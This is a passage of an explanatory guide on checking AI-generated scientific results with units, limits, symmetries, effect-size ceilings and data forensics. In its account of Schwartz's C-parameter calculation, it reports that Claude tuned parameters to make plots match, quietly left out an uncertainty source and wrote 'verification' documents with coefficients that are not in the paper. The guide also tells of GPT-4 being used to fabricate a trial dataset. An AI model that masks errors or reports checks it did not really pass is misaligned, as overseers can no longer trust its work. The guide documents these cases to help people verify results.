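White also gave the wrong figure to general-purpose AI agents in a note that presented it as a published result. All six runs accepted the figure, although each report also contained a formula that implies 1/√2. The error led one run to the opposite conclusion about the filaments. The test covered one task and one family of models, so other agents may do better.

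When White let the power of m vary freely, the best fit to the same data was 0.617, not 0.5. A fit like this always passes a dimensional check, because the constant in front can take whatever unit balances the two sides. If that unit is strange, the formula may leave out a physical quantity, or a simple power may just not describe the data well.

*AI Buckingham* (Cheng, Zhang and He, 2026) uses a language model to identify the quantities in a written description and assign their dimensions. A reviewing model compares these with a library of 247 entries and can send them back once for revision. Ordinary software then does the algebra to find the possible dimensionless groups, and uses data to identify which ones matter, because the Buckingham theorem doesn't rank them. For the flow in a type of electrical generator, six quantities gave two groups, but 483 simulations showed that one combination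 was enough. The magnetic field had almost no effect over the range tested.

Cheng and colleagues measured how much the review helped in 600 trials on ten physical systems. To succeed, the model had to identify the right quantities as well as their dimensions. Revision raised the success rate by 52.5 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, an older small model, but by only 2 points for the newer GPT-5 mini. On the generator problem, GPT-4o mini failed all 20 of its first attempts, while GPT-5 mini passed 18.

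### How much a pass is worth

The strongest models now seem to make few mistakes in written derivations that this check can catch. None of the errors that Chandra and colleagues describe is a plain unit error. One is a sign error that a model made early on and carried through a set of linked problems. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) found that stronger models usually apply the right physics, but may still miscalculate, substitute a familiar textbook result or answer a different question from the one asked. A textbook result for the same quantity has the right dimension, so it will pass the check. An answer to a different question sometimes has the wrong units, so it is worth checking that the final units suit the question.

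Suppose that 20% of a model's results are wrong and that only 5% of the wrong ones have inconsistent dimensions. A result that passes a dimensional check then has about a 19% chance of being wrong, down from 20%. A failure is far more informative. If the check wrongly rejects one correct result in a thousand, perhaps because the reader misunderstood a symbol, a result that fails has about a 93% chance of being wrong.

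Checking the units of a short formula takes a minute or two, so it is still worth doing, but passing the check is little reason to trust the result. Checking units probably catches more errors where numbers move between files, programs and people, because a number can lose its unit along the way.

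## Testing a formula with limits, symmetries and conservation laws

The wrong wave formula ω² = gk + σ²k⁵/(ρ²g) has consistent units, but it fails for water in orbit, where g is close to zero. Surface tension should still make a disturbed surface ripple there, but because the last term has g in its denominator, the predicted frequency goes to infinity as g goes to zero. Weightless water is a limiting case, an extreme or special value of a parameter at which the right answer is already known. Limiting cases test the structure of a formula, while a units check leaves most of that structure untested.

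### The procedure

The same steps work for most formulas:

1. List every parameter.
2. Send each one to zero and to infinity, and set any two of the same kind equal. Write down what should happen before working out what the formula gives.
3. Swap quantities whose labels are arbitrary, and change anything that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the direction of the axes.
4. Find something that must stay constant, such as energy or electric charge, and calculate whether it does.
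5. Test one ordinary case, in which no parameter is extreme, by another route.

Like an estimate of size, the prediction in step 2 has to be independent of the formula. Hofmann and colleagues give the example of substituting an angle of 27° into a formula for acceleration down a slope, where nobody knows what the result should be without measuring it. Angles of 0° and 90° do test the formula, because the block should stay put at 0° and fall freely at 90°. Setting two quantities equal can be just as useful. *Blending physical knowledge with mathematical form in physics problem solving* (2018) suggests considering what happens when two spring constants are equal. For instance, two identical springs joined end to end must be half as stiff as one.

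### Two masses over a pulley

Suppose two masses, m₁ and m₂, hang from a light string over a pulley of radius r. The string doesn't slip and the bearing has no friction. The pulley's moment of inertia I measures how hard it is to spin. The acceleration, counted as positive when m₁ falls, is

a = (m₁ − m₂)g / (m₁ + m₂ + I/r²).

Now suppose an AI system had produced this instead:

a = (m₁ − m₂)g / √((m₁ + m₂)² + (I/r²)²).

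| Test | What must happen | What both formulas give |
|---|---|---|
| m₁ = m₂ | The masses balance | 0 |
| m₁ → ∞ | m₁ falls freely | g |
| I → 0 | The textbook result for a weightless pulley | (m₁ − m₂)g/(m₁ + m₂) |
| I → ∞ | The pulley is too hard to turn | 0 |
| Swap m₁ and m₂ | The same motion in reverse | −a |

The wrong formula has the right units and passes every test in the table. Its result is never more than 41% too high, so an order-of-magnitude estimate won't reveal the error either. But with m₁ at 2 kilograms and m₂ and I/r² both at 1 kilogram, the correct acceleration is 0.25g and the wrong formula gives about 0.32g.

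An energy balance shows the error. If m₁ falls a distance h of one metre from rest, gravity supplies (m₁ − m₂)gh, or 9.8 joules. The masses reach a speed v, where v² = 2ah, and the total kinetic energy of the masses and the pulley is ½(m₁ + m₂ + I/r²)v². This comes to 9.8 joules with the correct acceleration but 12.4 joules with the wrong one, about a quarter more than gravity supplied.

A reader can also put the answer back into the equations of motion at the same ordinary point. The string pulls with a force of m₁(g − a) on one side and m₂(g + a) on the other, and the difference must equal (I/r²)a to turn the pulley. The correct answer gives a difference of 14.7 − 12.3 = 2.4 newtons, which matches (I/r²)a after rounding. The wrong answer gives only 0.5 newtons, but turning the pulley at that acceleration would take 3.1 newtons.

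A more careful look at the limits would have worked too. Both formulas give the right acceleration as I goes to zero, but they differ when I is small. If I/r² is 1% of m₁ + m₂, the correct formula puts the acceleration about 1% below its value for a weightless pulley, while the wrong one puts it only 0.005% below. The 1% drop must be right because, if all the pulley's mass is in the rim, the rim moves as fast as the string and adds 1% to the mass that gravity has to move.

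### Changing what shouldn't matter

Symmetry tests can also pass a wrong answer. *PhySense* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a set of 380 physics problems, includes a square grid of 25 points joined by equal resistors. One corner is at zero volts, the opposite corner is at V and a third is at V/2. A reflection across the diagonal through the third corner swaps the zero corner with the V corner, so every point on that diagonal must be at V/2. A physicist can see this in a moment, while solving the circuit directly means finding 22 unknown voltages.

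The same reflection requires the voltages at any two mirrored points to add up to V. A solver might guess V/4 for the point diagonally next to the zero corner and 3V/4 for its mirror image. These add up to V, but the true values are about 0.33V and 0.67V.

The right symmetry test can expose mistakes that specialists make. *Solving tricky quantum optics problems with assistance from (artificial) intelligence* (Pandey, Hebbe Madhusudhana and colleagues, 2025) poses a problem about atoms whose lowest energy level has three sublevels, labelled −1, 0 and 1. A third of the atoms start in each. Polarised light keeps exciting atoms, which then fall back, until they have all landed in states the light can't excite. The AI answered that every atom ends up in sublevel 0, which is also most physicists' first answer.

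Physicists define the sublevels relative to an axis they are free to choose, so the choice can't affect what happens to the atoms. Pandey and colleagues asked the AI to solve the problem again with the axis along the light's polarisation. With this axis, the light excites only the third of the atoms in sublevel 0. These end up split equally between the other two sublevels, which then hold half the atoms each. Converting back to the original axis gives populations of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The AI then acknowledged that its first answer was wrong. It had done both calculations, but the physicists had chosen the new axis.

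### Schwartz's calculation with Claude

In March 2026, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz published a detailed account of checking a much longer derivation. In the last two weeks of December 2025, he had supervised Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation at the level of a second-year graduate student, using only text prompts. The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles from an electron-positron collision. The standard approximations break down at a kink in the C-parameter's distribution called the Sudakov shoulder, and the project was to correct the prediction there. Schwartz deliberately chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself.

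After three days, Claude had completed 65 of 102 planned tasks and written a 20-page draft with professional-looking equations and plots that matched expectations. Schwartz then read the draft closely and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree instead of finding the errors behind the disagreement. When Schwartz questioned a term containing ln 3, Claude admitted to "just masking the problem".

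A later plot had a convincing uncertainty band around the curve. Schwartz had asked for the band to combine three sources of uncertainty, but Claude had decided one was too large and left it out. It had also smoothed the curve.

The most serious error was in the factorization formula, which splits the prediction into pieces that physicists can calculate separately. Every later result depended on it. Claude had copied the formula from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and even Schwartz missed the problem at first, then needed hours to confirm it. He corrected it with one prompt, telling Claude that its treatment of particles moving in nearly the same direction was wrong and had to be derived from first principles.

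Schwartz then took Claude through the field's standard cross-checks. One is renormalization-group invariance. The calculation divides the physics at an arbitrary energy μ, and the final prediction can't depend on where the division falls. In a toy version, one piece contributes ln(Q/μ) and another ln(μ/k), where Q is the energy of the collision and k is the energy of a low-energy particle. The sum is ln(Q/k), which doesn't contain μ. If a mistake doubled the first piece, a −ln μ would be left over. A wrong constant could still pass, because it doesn't contain μ. None of the models in the project managed to sort out a stray ln(4π).

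The other check Schwartz names is the fixed-order limit. The new formula sums an infinite series of corrections, much as e^(−x) sums 1 − x + x²/2 and so on. When physicists expand the formula for a weak force, its first few terms must match those they have calculated directly.

Each of these checks exposed bugs in the equations or the code. Even with only a brief instruction, Claude ran each one in about five minutes, while a student who didn't know the check might need two weeks. But Claude had not known which checks to run.

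Schwartz also had to make sure the checks were real. When he asked whether the formulas expanded correctly to fixed order, Claude kept writing "verification" documents with coefficients that weren't in the paper. In the code, Claude had simplified one formula to a known result multiplied by a correction factor. Setting the factor to 1 gave the known result, but this would have happened whatever expression the factor stood for, so the limit tested nothing. Someone who receives a list of passed limits from an AI system should ask for the algebra and check whether the formula could have failed them.

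One error resembled the wrong pulley formula. Claude asserted that a low-energy particle raises the C-parameter in proportion to its energy. When Schwartz made it start again from first principles, the increase turned out to be proportional to the square of the particle's momentum out of the plane. Both versions vanish as the particle's energy goes to zero, so that limit distinguishes them only by how they approach zero.

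The paper took more than 110 drafts. Its final plot looks similar to the tuned one, so a reader could not have told by looking which was correct. Having GPT and Gemini check the work helped, although all three models sometimes missed the same terms. This is one expert's account of one project. Newer models are much stronger, but the *FrontierPhysics* results show that weak rigour remains a problem.

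### A formula found by a model

Checks like these also supported a formula that a model had guessed about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Each gluon has a plus or minus helicity, which describes how it spins relative to its motion. The amplitude of a process determines its probability. For decades physicists had a standard argument that, in the simplest approximation, the amplitude is zero when exactly one gluon has minus helicity. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) showed that the argument fails when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way, which requires complex momenta or a mathematical spacetime with two time directions.

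Guevara and colleagues gave explicit expressions for up to six gluons, by which point there were already 32 terms. In one region of momenta these shrank to short products. GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured a general formula for that region, and an internal OpenAI model then proved it. For four gluons the formula is

A₄ = ½(s₁₂ + s₂₃) × ½(s₃₄ + s₄₁),

where each s is +1 or −1, depending on the momenta of the two gluons. Weinberg's soft theorem says what must happen when one gluon's energy goes to zero: the amplitude must become the one for the remaining gluons multiplied by a known factor. In the formula above, the first bracket with its ½ is the three-gluon amplitude, and the second is exactly the factor that the theorem requires when gluon 4 fades away.

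The symmetry tests require that moving the first gluon to the end of the list leave the amplitude unchanged, and that certain sums over reordered gluons equal zero. Guevara and colleagues confirmed that the formula meets these conditions, although none is evident from looking at it. They also checked it by hand against the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method equivalent to adding up all the contributing processes. The recursion applies at ordinary momenta as well as extreme ones, so this check covers the gap that the pulley example revealed.

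Limits are more informative here than they are for the pulley. The amplitude is constant within each region of momenta and jumps only at the boundaries, so checking it in a limit that reaches a region checks it throughout that region. The pulley's acceleration varies smoothly, so a formula that is correct in the limits may still be wrong between them.

*Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026) describes the result as confirming an earlier conjecture that these amplitudes are nonzero for special momenta. A checker who relied on the familiar claim that they are always zero would have rejected a correct formula.

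### When the conditions build the answer

Physicists sometimes use symmetries and limits to construct an answer, and the same conditions then can't also test it. A 2026 calculation of particle scattering in a simplified theory illustrates the difference between these two uses. It extended an earlier calculation from eight loops, which are successive layers of quantum corrections, to nine. Matt von Hippel, a physicist turned science writer, had challenged AI companies to make progress in his old field, and it took a month for someone to succeed (von Hippel, 2026, *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*).

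Claude calculated a nine-loop scattering amplitude using the bootstrap, an established method that starts from a large set of candidate functions and eliminates those that break physical laws. An answer built this way satisfies those laws automatically, so it had to be checked in other ways. According to the newspaper report by 张 (2026), *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算*, Claude did the calculation by two separate routes, and the results matched on all of the more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients. Lance Dixon, who had worked on the eight-loop result, then verified the answer independently.

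A group led by the physicist He Song at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reached nine loops at almost the same time, with less help from AI, and went on to ten. Its results give the key mathematical structure of the answer but not the complete function. 韩 (2026) explains in *我国科学家借助新方法与AI，突破最大超对称杨–米尔斯理论高圈计算难关* that the group used symmetry from the start to break the problem into smaller parts, where others might have kept it for a final check.

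### Choosing the limit

Choosing which limit to take requires knowledge of the physics, even though computing it usually takes only a line or two of algebra. If the pulley's radius shrinks to zero while I stays fixed, I/r² becomes infinite and the masses stop accelerating. But if the pulley is a solid disc of fixed mass M, then I = ½Mr², so I/r² stays at ½M and the acceleration doesn't change. Both calculations are correct, and the formula alone doesn't determine which one describes the real pulley.

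A checker also has to confirm that a conservation law applies before using it to test a formula. The energy balance works because the bearing has no friction. The momentum of the two masses isn't conserved, since gravity and the pulley's support both act on the system, so a checker who assumed it was would reject the right formula.

When testing a formula, the case where two parameters are equal can be easy to overlook. Pandey and colleagues asked Gemini about an atom that light drives back and forth between two states. If only one state decays quickly, the oscillation disappears. If both decay equally quickly, the oscillation continues as it fades, because every part of the solution shrinks by the same factor. Gemini missed the equal-decay case, although an updated model released during the study got it right on the first attempt. A checker who tried only zero and infinity for the decay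 rates could have missed it too.

Physics students rarely make such checks unless someone asks them to. *Analytic Framework for Students' Use of Mathematics in Upper-Division Physics* (2013) found that advanced undergraduates seldom offered checks of their own, but when 71 of them were told to check units on an exam, 80% did so correctly. In the interviews for *A cross-context look at upper-division student difficulties with integration* (2019), no student checked the final expression unprompted. Students were also less inclined to check how a function approaches its limit than whether it reaches the right value, and they had more difficulty with the first check, which is the one the wrong pulley formula fails.

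In the same interviews, three pairs of students wrongly ruled out one of the proposed answers because they expected an expression to become infinite as a distance went to zero. That expectation is right for the electric potential of a point charge, but the potential at the centre of a charged ring is finite because all the charge is a radius away.

Students may not see many examples of checking either. *TA-designed vs. research-oriented problem solutions* (2016) examined solutions that new teaching assistants wrote for introductory students, and none included a check of the answer. These studies cover coursework and people early in their training, so they provide little evidence of how often working physicists check limits. *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions* (2026) found that how well students judged an AI system's solution depended largely on whether they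 could use physics and mathematics to examine its reasoning. It recommends explicitly teaching units and limiting cases as part of problem solving.

A reader from outside a field can ask a specialist which checks a result must pass, preferably before the AI system starts work. Von Hippel, whom Anthropic had paid for the guest post on its site, wrote on the blog 4gravitons that the nine-loop problem happened to be "particularly easy to verify". He advised Anthropic to contact one of the scientists involved before attempting any other problem on his list, partly to make sure it understood the question and had a plan for verifying the answer.

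## Judging whether an effect is too large to believe

Many results include no formula to test. When an AI system analyses an experiment on people, it usually reports a difference, such as how much better one group did than another. The size of that difference, called the effect size, is separate from how statistically certain it is. A reader can compare it with established effects if they are all expressed on the same scale.

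### A common scale

The usual measure of effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. *Impossibly hungry judges* (Lakens, 2017) uses height as a familiar comparison. Dutch men of 21 are about 13 centimetres taller on average than Dutch women of the same age, a d of about 2.

Psychologists also report correlations (r), which can be converted to d with the formula d = 2r/√(1 − r²) when the two groups are of equal size. Ozer and Funder (2019) regard a correlation of 0.40 (a d of about 0.87) or more in psychology as probably "a gross overestimate". Lakens looked through a large review for the biggest effects in the psychology of law. One of them, with a d of 1.62, is that a jury usually ends up with the verdict most of its members favoured at the start.

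Most effects are far smaller. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) collected results from recent economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials. In the papers released since May 2026, the average squared effect was 0.040, so a typical effect was about √0.040 = 0.2 standard deviations.

The middle column of the table gives the chance that a random member of the higher group beats a random member of the lower one, if both groups follow bell curves with the same spread.

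| d | Chance of beating the other group | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | Typical effect in recent economics trials (Vivalt) |
| 0.87 | 73% | Point at which Ozer and Funder suspect an overestimate |
| 1.62 | 87% | Juries adopting their initial majority's verdict (Lakens) |
| 2 | 92% | Height of Dutch men and women (Lakens) |

These anchors apply to research on people. A well-controlled chemistry experiment may have so little scatter that a d of 20 is ordinary, and comparing raw sizes makes more sense there. Even in research on people, d rises if researchers recruit a narrow range of participants, because that shrinks the standard deviation.

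### Finding the ceiling

With the effect on a familiar scale, a checker can take three steps:

1. Find the largest well-established effect on the same outcome.
2. Ask what mechanism would let the new cause exceed it, and how many people that mechanism could reach.
3. Shrink the estimate towards what is usual in the field.

For the first step, *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (Gelman, Krefman and colleagues, 2026) suggests looking for effects that someone had a strong incentive to measure well. Heavy smoking shortens life by about 8 years, which gives a rough upper bound for most other influences on lifespan. For a classroom programme, a useful comparison is the rise in test scores over a whole year of school.

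The second step is easier after converting the average effect back into effects on individuals. Gelman and colleagues start from X, the effect on someone for whom the treatment works as intended. Real effects might range from 0 to X, with an average of X/2. If half the participants never respond, perhaps because they don't take the pill, the average over everyone is X/4. In marketing, where perhaps 90% of people ignore an intervention, it is X/20. These shares are only defaults, but they show how a large effect on some people can become a small average effect.

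Gelman and colleagues apply this reasoning to a 2013 evaluation that found an early-childhood programme had raised adult earnings by 42%. If half the children gained nothing, the other half would have had to gain 84% on average, from a programme they had attended some twenty years earlier. Gelman and colleagues conclude that the 42% figure is probably a wild overestimate.

Researchers can sometimes measure the largest effect an outcome is likely to show. The psychologist Joseph Hilgard proposed doing this with a maximal positive control, an experiment that uses a deliberately extreme manipulation. He tried it on a 2013 study by Hasan and colleagues, in which people played violent or non-violent video games for 20 minutes a day. By the third day the two groups differed by 3.5 standard deviations, far more than Dutch men and women differ in height. Hilgard's much stronger manipulation produced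 an effect about half that size.

Three researchers from the original study, Bushman, Hasan and Bègue (2022), objected in *Applied to video game violence, maximal positive controls* that Hilgard's participants had watched about two minutes of game footage in one session, while theirs had played for an hour over three days. They had expected the effect to build up, and they said that earlier studies of media violence had found larger effects. They also argued that the proper test of an implausible result is to repeat the study exactly.

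The objection about exposure matters most, because a ceiling is valid only if the extreme manipulation is stronger than the one in question. But people watch and play violent games for far longer than an hour, so an effect that grew this fast should be obvious outside the laboratory. Hilgard's experiment is a good reason to ask for the data and a replication, though it can't prove the original result wrong.

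Known correlations can also impose a ceiling. Van Tilburg and van Tilburg (2023), in *Impossible hypotheses and effect size limits*, point out that relations among several variables limit one another, so some hypothesised effects are mathematically impossible. For example, if A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and B and C have a correlation of 0.1, the correlation between A and C must lie between

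0.8 × 0.1 − √(1 − 0.8²) × √(1 − 0.1²) ≈ −0.52

and 0.68, which comes from adding the last term instead of subtracting it. A reported correlation of 0.75 between A and C would therefore mean that at least one of the three figures was wrong for that population.

### Shrinking the estimate

Suppose that true effects in a field centre on 0 with a spread of 0.2, and that a new study reports a d of 0.9 with a standard error of 0.3. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. This one is three standard errors from zero, which most journals would treat as strong evidence. If the field's effects and the chance errors both follow bell curves, the best guess at the true effect is

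0.9 × 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.9 × 0.04 / 0.13 ≈ 0.28.

The fraction is the variation in true effects divided by the total variation in the estimate. Here chance accounts for more than two-thirds of the total, so the estimate shrinks to less than a third of its original size. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.60.

With a standard error of 0.05, the same estimate would shrink only to 0.85, but it still wouldn't be safe to believe. An effect of 0.9 measured that precisely is more than four standard deviations from what the field's record would predict, and the formula assumes that chance is the only source of error. An article in The Psychologist divides an observed effect into the true effect, random noise and bias. Collecting more data reduces the noise but not the bias. If an AI system analyses a million records with code that compares the wrong groups, the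 answer will be wrong even though the standard error is tiny.

When an effect is both huge and precise, the first thing to look for is a mistake in the data or the code. In *Do a sanity check on your experiments*, Reiter recalls a student whose simple AI model scored 100% on a difficult task. Reiter told the student that the test answers had probably leaked into the model's data.

### Why small studies overstate effects

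Chance errors are especially misleading after someone has selected the statistically significant results. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) defines the exaggeration ratio as the average size of a statistically significant estimate divided by the size of the true effect. To calculate it, a checker needs the study's standard error and a realistic effect size from outside the study.

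Suppose the true effect is 0.2 in the study with a standard error of 0.3, which corresponds to about 22 people in each of two groups. By the usual standard, an estimate is significant only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here is 0.59. Every significant estimate is therefore at least about three times the size of the true effect. On average, significant estimates are about 3.6 times its size, and about one in 25 has the wrong sign.

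The problem nearly disappears when a study has high power, meaning a good chance of detecting the effect. Gelman and Carlin calculate an exaggeration ratio of only 1.12 at 80% power. Reaching that power for a true effect of 0.2 would take nearly 400 people in each group.

Their main example is a 2007 claim that beautiful parents have more daughters. Among nearly 3,000 survey respondents, 56% of the first children of the most attractive parents were girls, compared with 48% for the others. The difference of 8 percentage points was significant, with a standard error of 3.3. But earlier research on birth ratios had mostly found differences of about 1 point, rising to 3 in famine or extreme poverty, so Gelman and Carlin expected any true difference to be well under 1 point. They calculated how a significant result from a study of this size would behave:

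| True difference | Average overstatement | Chance of the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 77 times | 46% |
| 0.3 points | 25 times | 40% |
| 1 point | 8 times | 19% |

In *More on my paper with John Carlin*, Gelman (2016) later wrote that he wouldn't normally use these tools himself because he would rather not summarise results by their statistical significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising, given how firmly the original paper recommends them. Shrinkage avoids Gelman's objection because it needs no significance threshold. The exaggeration ratio is still useful when results have already been selected for significance, such as when an AI system runs hundreds of comparisons and reports the significant ones.

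### The parole judges

In 2011 Shai Danziger and colleagues published a study of Israeli parole decisions (1,112 of them, according to the writer Annie Duke). The judges took two meal breaks a day. They ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of the day and after each break, but the rate fell almost to zero by the end of each session. The researchers suggested that repeated decisions had left the judges mentally depleted, so they fell back on the easier choice of refusing.

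The psychologist Andreas Glöckner converted a drop in favourable rulings from 65% to 5% into a standardised effect. The odds fall from 0.65/0.35 to 0.05/0.95, a ratio of about 35. Multiplying the natural logarithm of that ratio by √3/π gives a d of 1.96, about the same as the height difference between Dutch men and women. Lakens argues that if hunger affected people this much, nobody would need a study to discover it, because schools would have stopped teaching before lunch and driving at that hour would be illegal.

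Mental depletion, the proposed mechanism, has also done badly in direct tests. A review of 83 articles had put its average effect at 0.62, but Vohs et al. (2021) found an effect of 0.06 in a preregistered test with 3,531 participants in 36 laboratories. They didn't study judges or meals, but the parole effect is more than thirty times larger than the one they found.

Lakens accepts that implausibility alone is no reason to dismiss a finding, but considers the hunger effect impossible. That is a good argument against hunger as the cause, but the rulings could still have followed the reported pattern for another reason. The cases may not have been heard in random order. If granting parole takes longer than refusing it, and judges avoid starting a long case just before a break, refusals will collect at the end of each session even if the judges become no harsher. Glöckner's *The irrational hungry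 judge effect revisited* used simulations to show that the original analysis overestimated the effect.

*Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) found that legal scholars still often cite the story as a reason to use AI in courts, despite these objections.

### The disowned materials preprint

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a preprint about an AI tool at a US company with over 1,000 researchers. He credited the tool with 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovation, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study*. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* notes that The Economist, The Wall Street Journal and the European Central Bank all cited the preprint.

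According to ITC.ua's *Not sure about the veracity*, the first person to raise doubts was a programmer trained in materials science, who asked MIT professors how the tool worked and how it had increased innovation. After a confidential review, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the preprint to be withdrawn. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists thanked in the preprint, said that nobody should rely on its findings. MIT has never explained what was wrong, citing student privacy.

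The effect sizes alone would have justified some questions. If half the researchers had gained nothing from the tool, the others would have had to discover 88% more materials on average. But nobody had a good estimate of the largest effect a new kind of tool could have, and many readers expected AI's effects to be large. Someone who invents data can also choose believable averages. The doubter asked about the mechanism, the second of the three steps, which required knowing how materials research works.

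### Forecasting results before they are known

If people can tell which effects are too large, they should be able to predict which findings will hold up when someone repeats the study. Anna Dreber, Colin Camerer and their colleagues tested this with prediction markets, in which researchers trade contracts that pay out if a study replicates. The price of a contract is an estimate of the probability that the study will replicate. According to Vivalt's summary of this and later research, human forecasts have predictive power but also systematic errors. Other researchers train software to make these predictions from features of published papers, such as their statistics. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) reports that groups of language models can match or come close to crowds of human forecasters.

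An early test of language models was BrainBench, which presents a real neuroscience abstract beside a copy with altered results. A person picks the real one, and researchers take a model's answer to be the version it rates as more probable. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) reports that models beat the experts and were more often right when they were confident. However, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on backwards text also did very well. This suggests that a model can pass the test by learning patterns in the literature, without reasoning about an experiment as a scientist would.

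Predicting an outcome from the design alone has proved harder. For *SciPredict* (2026), Sehwag, Lau and colleagues wrote 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models got 14% to 26% right, and human experts about 20%. The experts knew which of their predictions to trust, as their accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed at about 20% however predictable they judged the outcome to be. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are now about a year old.

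Vivalt's newer results are more encouraging. Vivalt gave several models the plans of economics studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect of the other papers. Vivalt also asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models they did so 75% to 83% of the time. Errors tended to be larger where these models gave wider ranges, so the width of a range partly indicated how far off the prediction might be. Economics trials may be more predictable than laboratory experiments, since most of their effects are small.

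A checker can use the same method by giving a fresh model the study's plan, without the results, and asking for a range. One correct result in five will fall outside an 80% range, so a miss is only a reason to look closer. A few papers accounted for much of the models' squared error in Vivalt's study, so the forecasts were worst where a checker most needs help.

Large real effects are especially hard to judge. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had language models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs, then asked five models how much each change would alter the program's score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its predictions explained about half the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.49). All five models underestimated the largest effects. When a change improved the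 score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2 on average.

Any well-calibrated forecaster with incomplete information will show this pattern, though Bansal and colleagues treat it as a bias. If forecasts are right on average at every level, the slope of the predicted changes against the actual ones equals R². For Opus 5.5, R² was 0.49 and the slope was 0.61, so its forecasts were if anything too bold. This is shrinkage again, so a forecaster that is right to expect modest effects will still find every real breakthrough too large to believe.

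### When the surprise is real

Rejecting every implausibly large effect would have meant rejecting some important discoveries. In 1847 the physician Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution. About 11% of the mothers there died in 1846, and about 1% in 1848. That drop is equivalent to a d of well over 1, using the same conversion as for the parole figures. The germ theory of disease came later, so the effect had no accepted mechanism, and many doctors refused to believe it.

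But the evidence was much better than for the parole judges. The clinic handled thousands of births a year, so chance could not explain the fall. In a neighbouring clinic staffed by midwives, only about 3% of mothers had died in 1846. A death rate that low was therefore clearly possible, and the doctors' clinic had a problem that needed explaining.

A reader should therefore demand more evidence for an implausible result rather than reject it outright. Suppose only one in a hundred results of a certain size is real. Evidence that is nine times likelier if the effect is real than if it isn't would raise a 50% chance to 90%, but it would raise a 1% chance only to about 8%. Raising a 1% chance to 90% takes evidence that is about 900 times likelier if the effect is real.

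A larger study is often the simplest way to get that evidence. Suppose someone repeats the experiment that found 0.9, with ten times as many people. If the new study also finds 0.9, combining both studies with the field's record gives an estimate of about 0.75, up from 0.28 with only the first study. If it finds 0.2, the combined estimate is about 0.22.

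## Spotting data that could not have been measured

A larger study strengthens the evidence only if someone measured its data. An AI system may have invented some values, filled in others or smoothed away the noise, and the averages it reports can still look normal. A reader should therefore look at the individual values before any statistics.

### Plotting the data first

In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) tested how easily analysts skip this step. They made up a data set that supposedly gave the body mass index (BMI) and one day's step count for 1,786 people, with separate files for men and women. A plot of steps against BMI showed a gorilla waving. Yanai and Lercher asked some students to test three hypotheses, such as whether women who walked more had a lower BMI, and to say whether they could conclude anything else. They asked the other students only what they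 concluded from the data.

The odds of finding the gorilla were 4.8 times as high for students without a hypothesis (P = 0.034). The result covers only 33 students, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger. The difference arose because the students with hypotheses could answer their questions without a plot, and very often did. In *The data-hypothesis relationship*, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) accepted that bad hypotheses are a liability but disagreed that hypotheses in general are. An AI agent usually starts with a specific question too, so it may calculate an answer without plotting the data.

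### Inspecting the values

In 2023 the ophthalmologists Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare had GPT-4 invent a clinical trial comparing two kinds of corneal transplant. According to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, a real trial with 77 participants found in 2010 that the two operations gave similar results for up to two years. Giannaccare wanted to show that a model could produce convincing results within minutes, even ones that contradict the evidence. The biostatistician Jack Wilkinson and his colleague Zewen Lu examined the invented data for the journal Nature and found inconsistencies only after a thorough check.

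A blog post, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?*, examines the same data with a short program. Most of the measurements formed neat bell curves, and the complications matched the operations, but other signs showed that the data were fake. Each of these signs could have an innocent cause in another data set (see the last column of the table).

| What to check | Sign in the invented trial | Possible innocent cause elsewhere |
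|---|---|---|
| Missing values | None at all | Someone removed incomplete records |
| Duplicates | Repeated patient IDs with nonsensical entries for the two eyes | A faulty merge of two files |
| Range | Many patients aged exactly 17 | An age limit for joining the study |
| Rounding | Only five different values for sharpness of vision | A coarse measuring scale |
| Dates | Planned operations at weekends | A clinic that operates at weekends |
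| Relations between columns | Names that didn't match the patient's sex | Typing errors |

False data seem much easier to detect with access to individual patient records. Carlisle (2021), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, examined 526 trials submitted to the journal. He judged that 44% of the 153 trials with individual patient data contained false data, but only 2% of the 373 without. The two sets of trials may have differed in other ways, but a gap that large is hard to explain unless most false data go undetected in summaries.

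### How much scatter to expect

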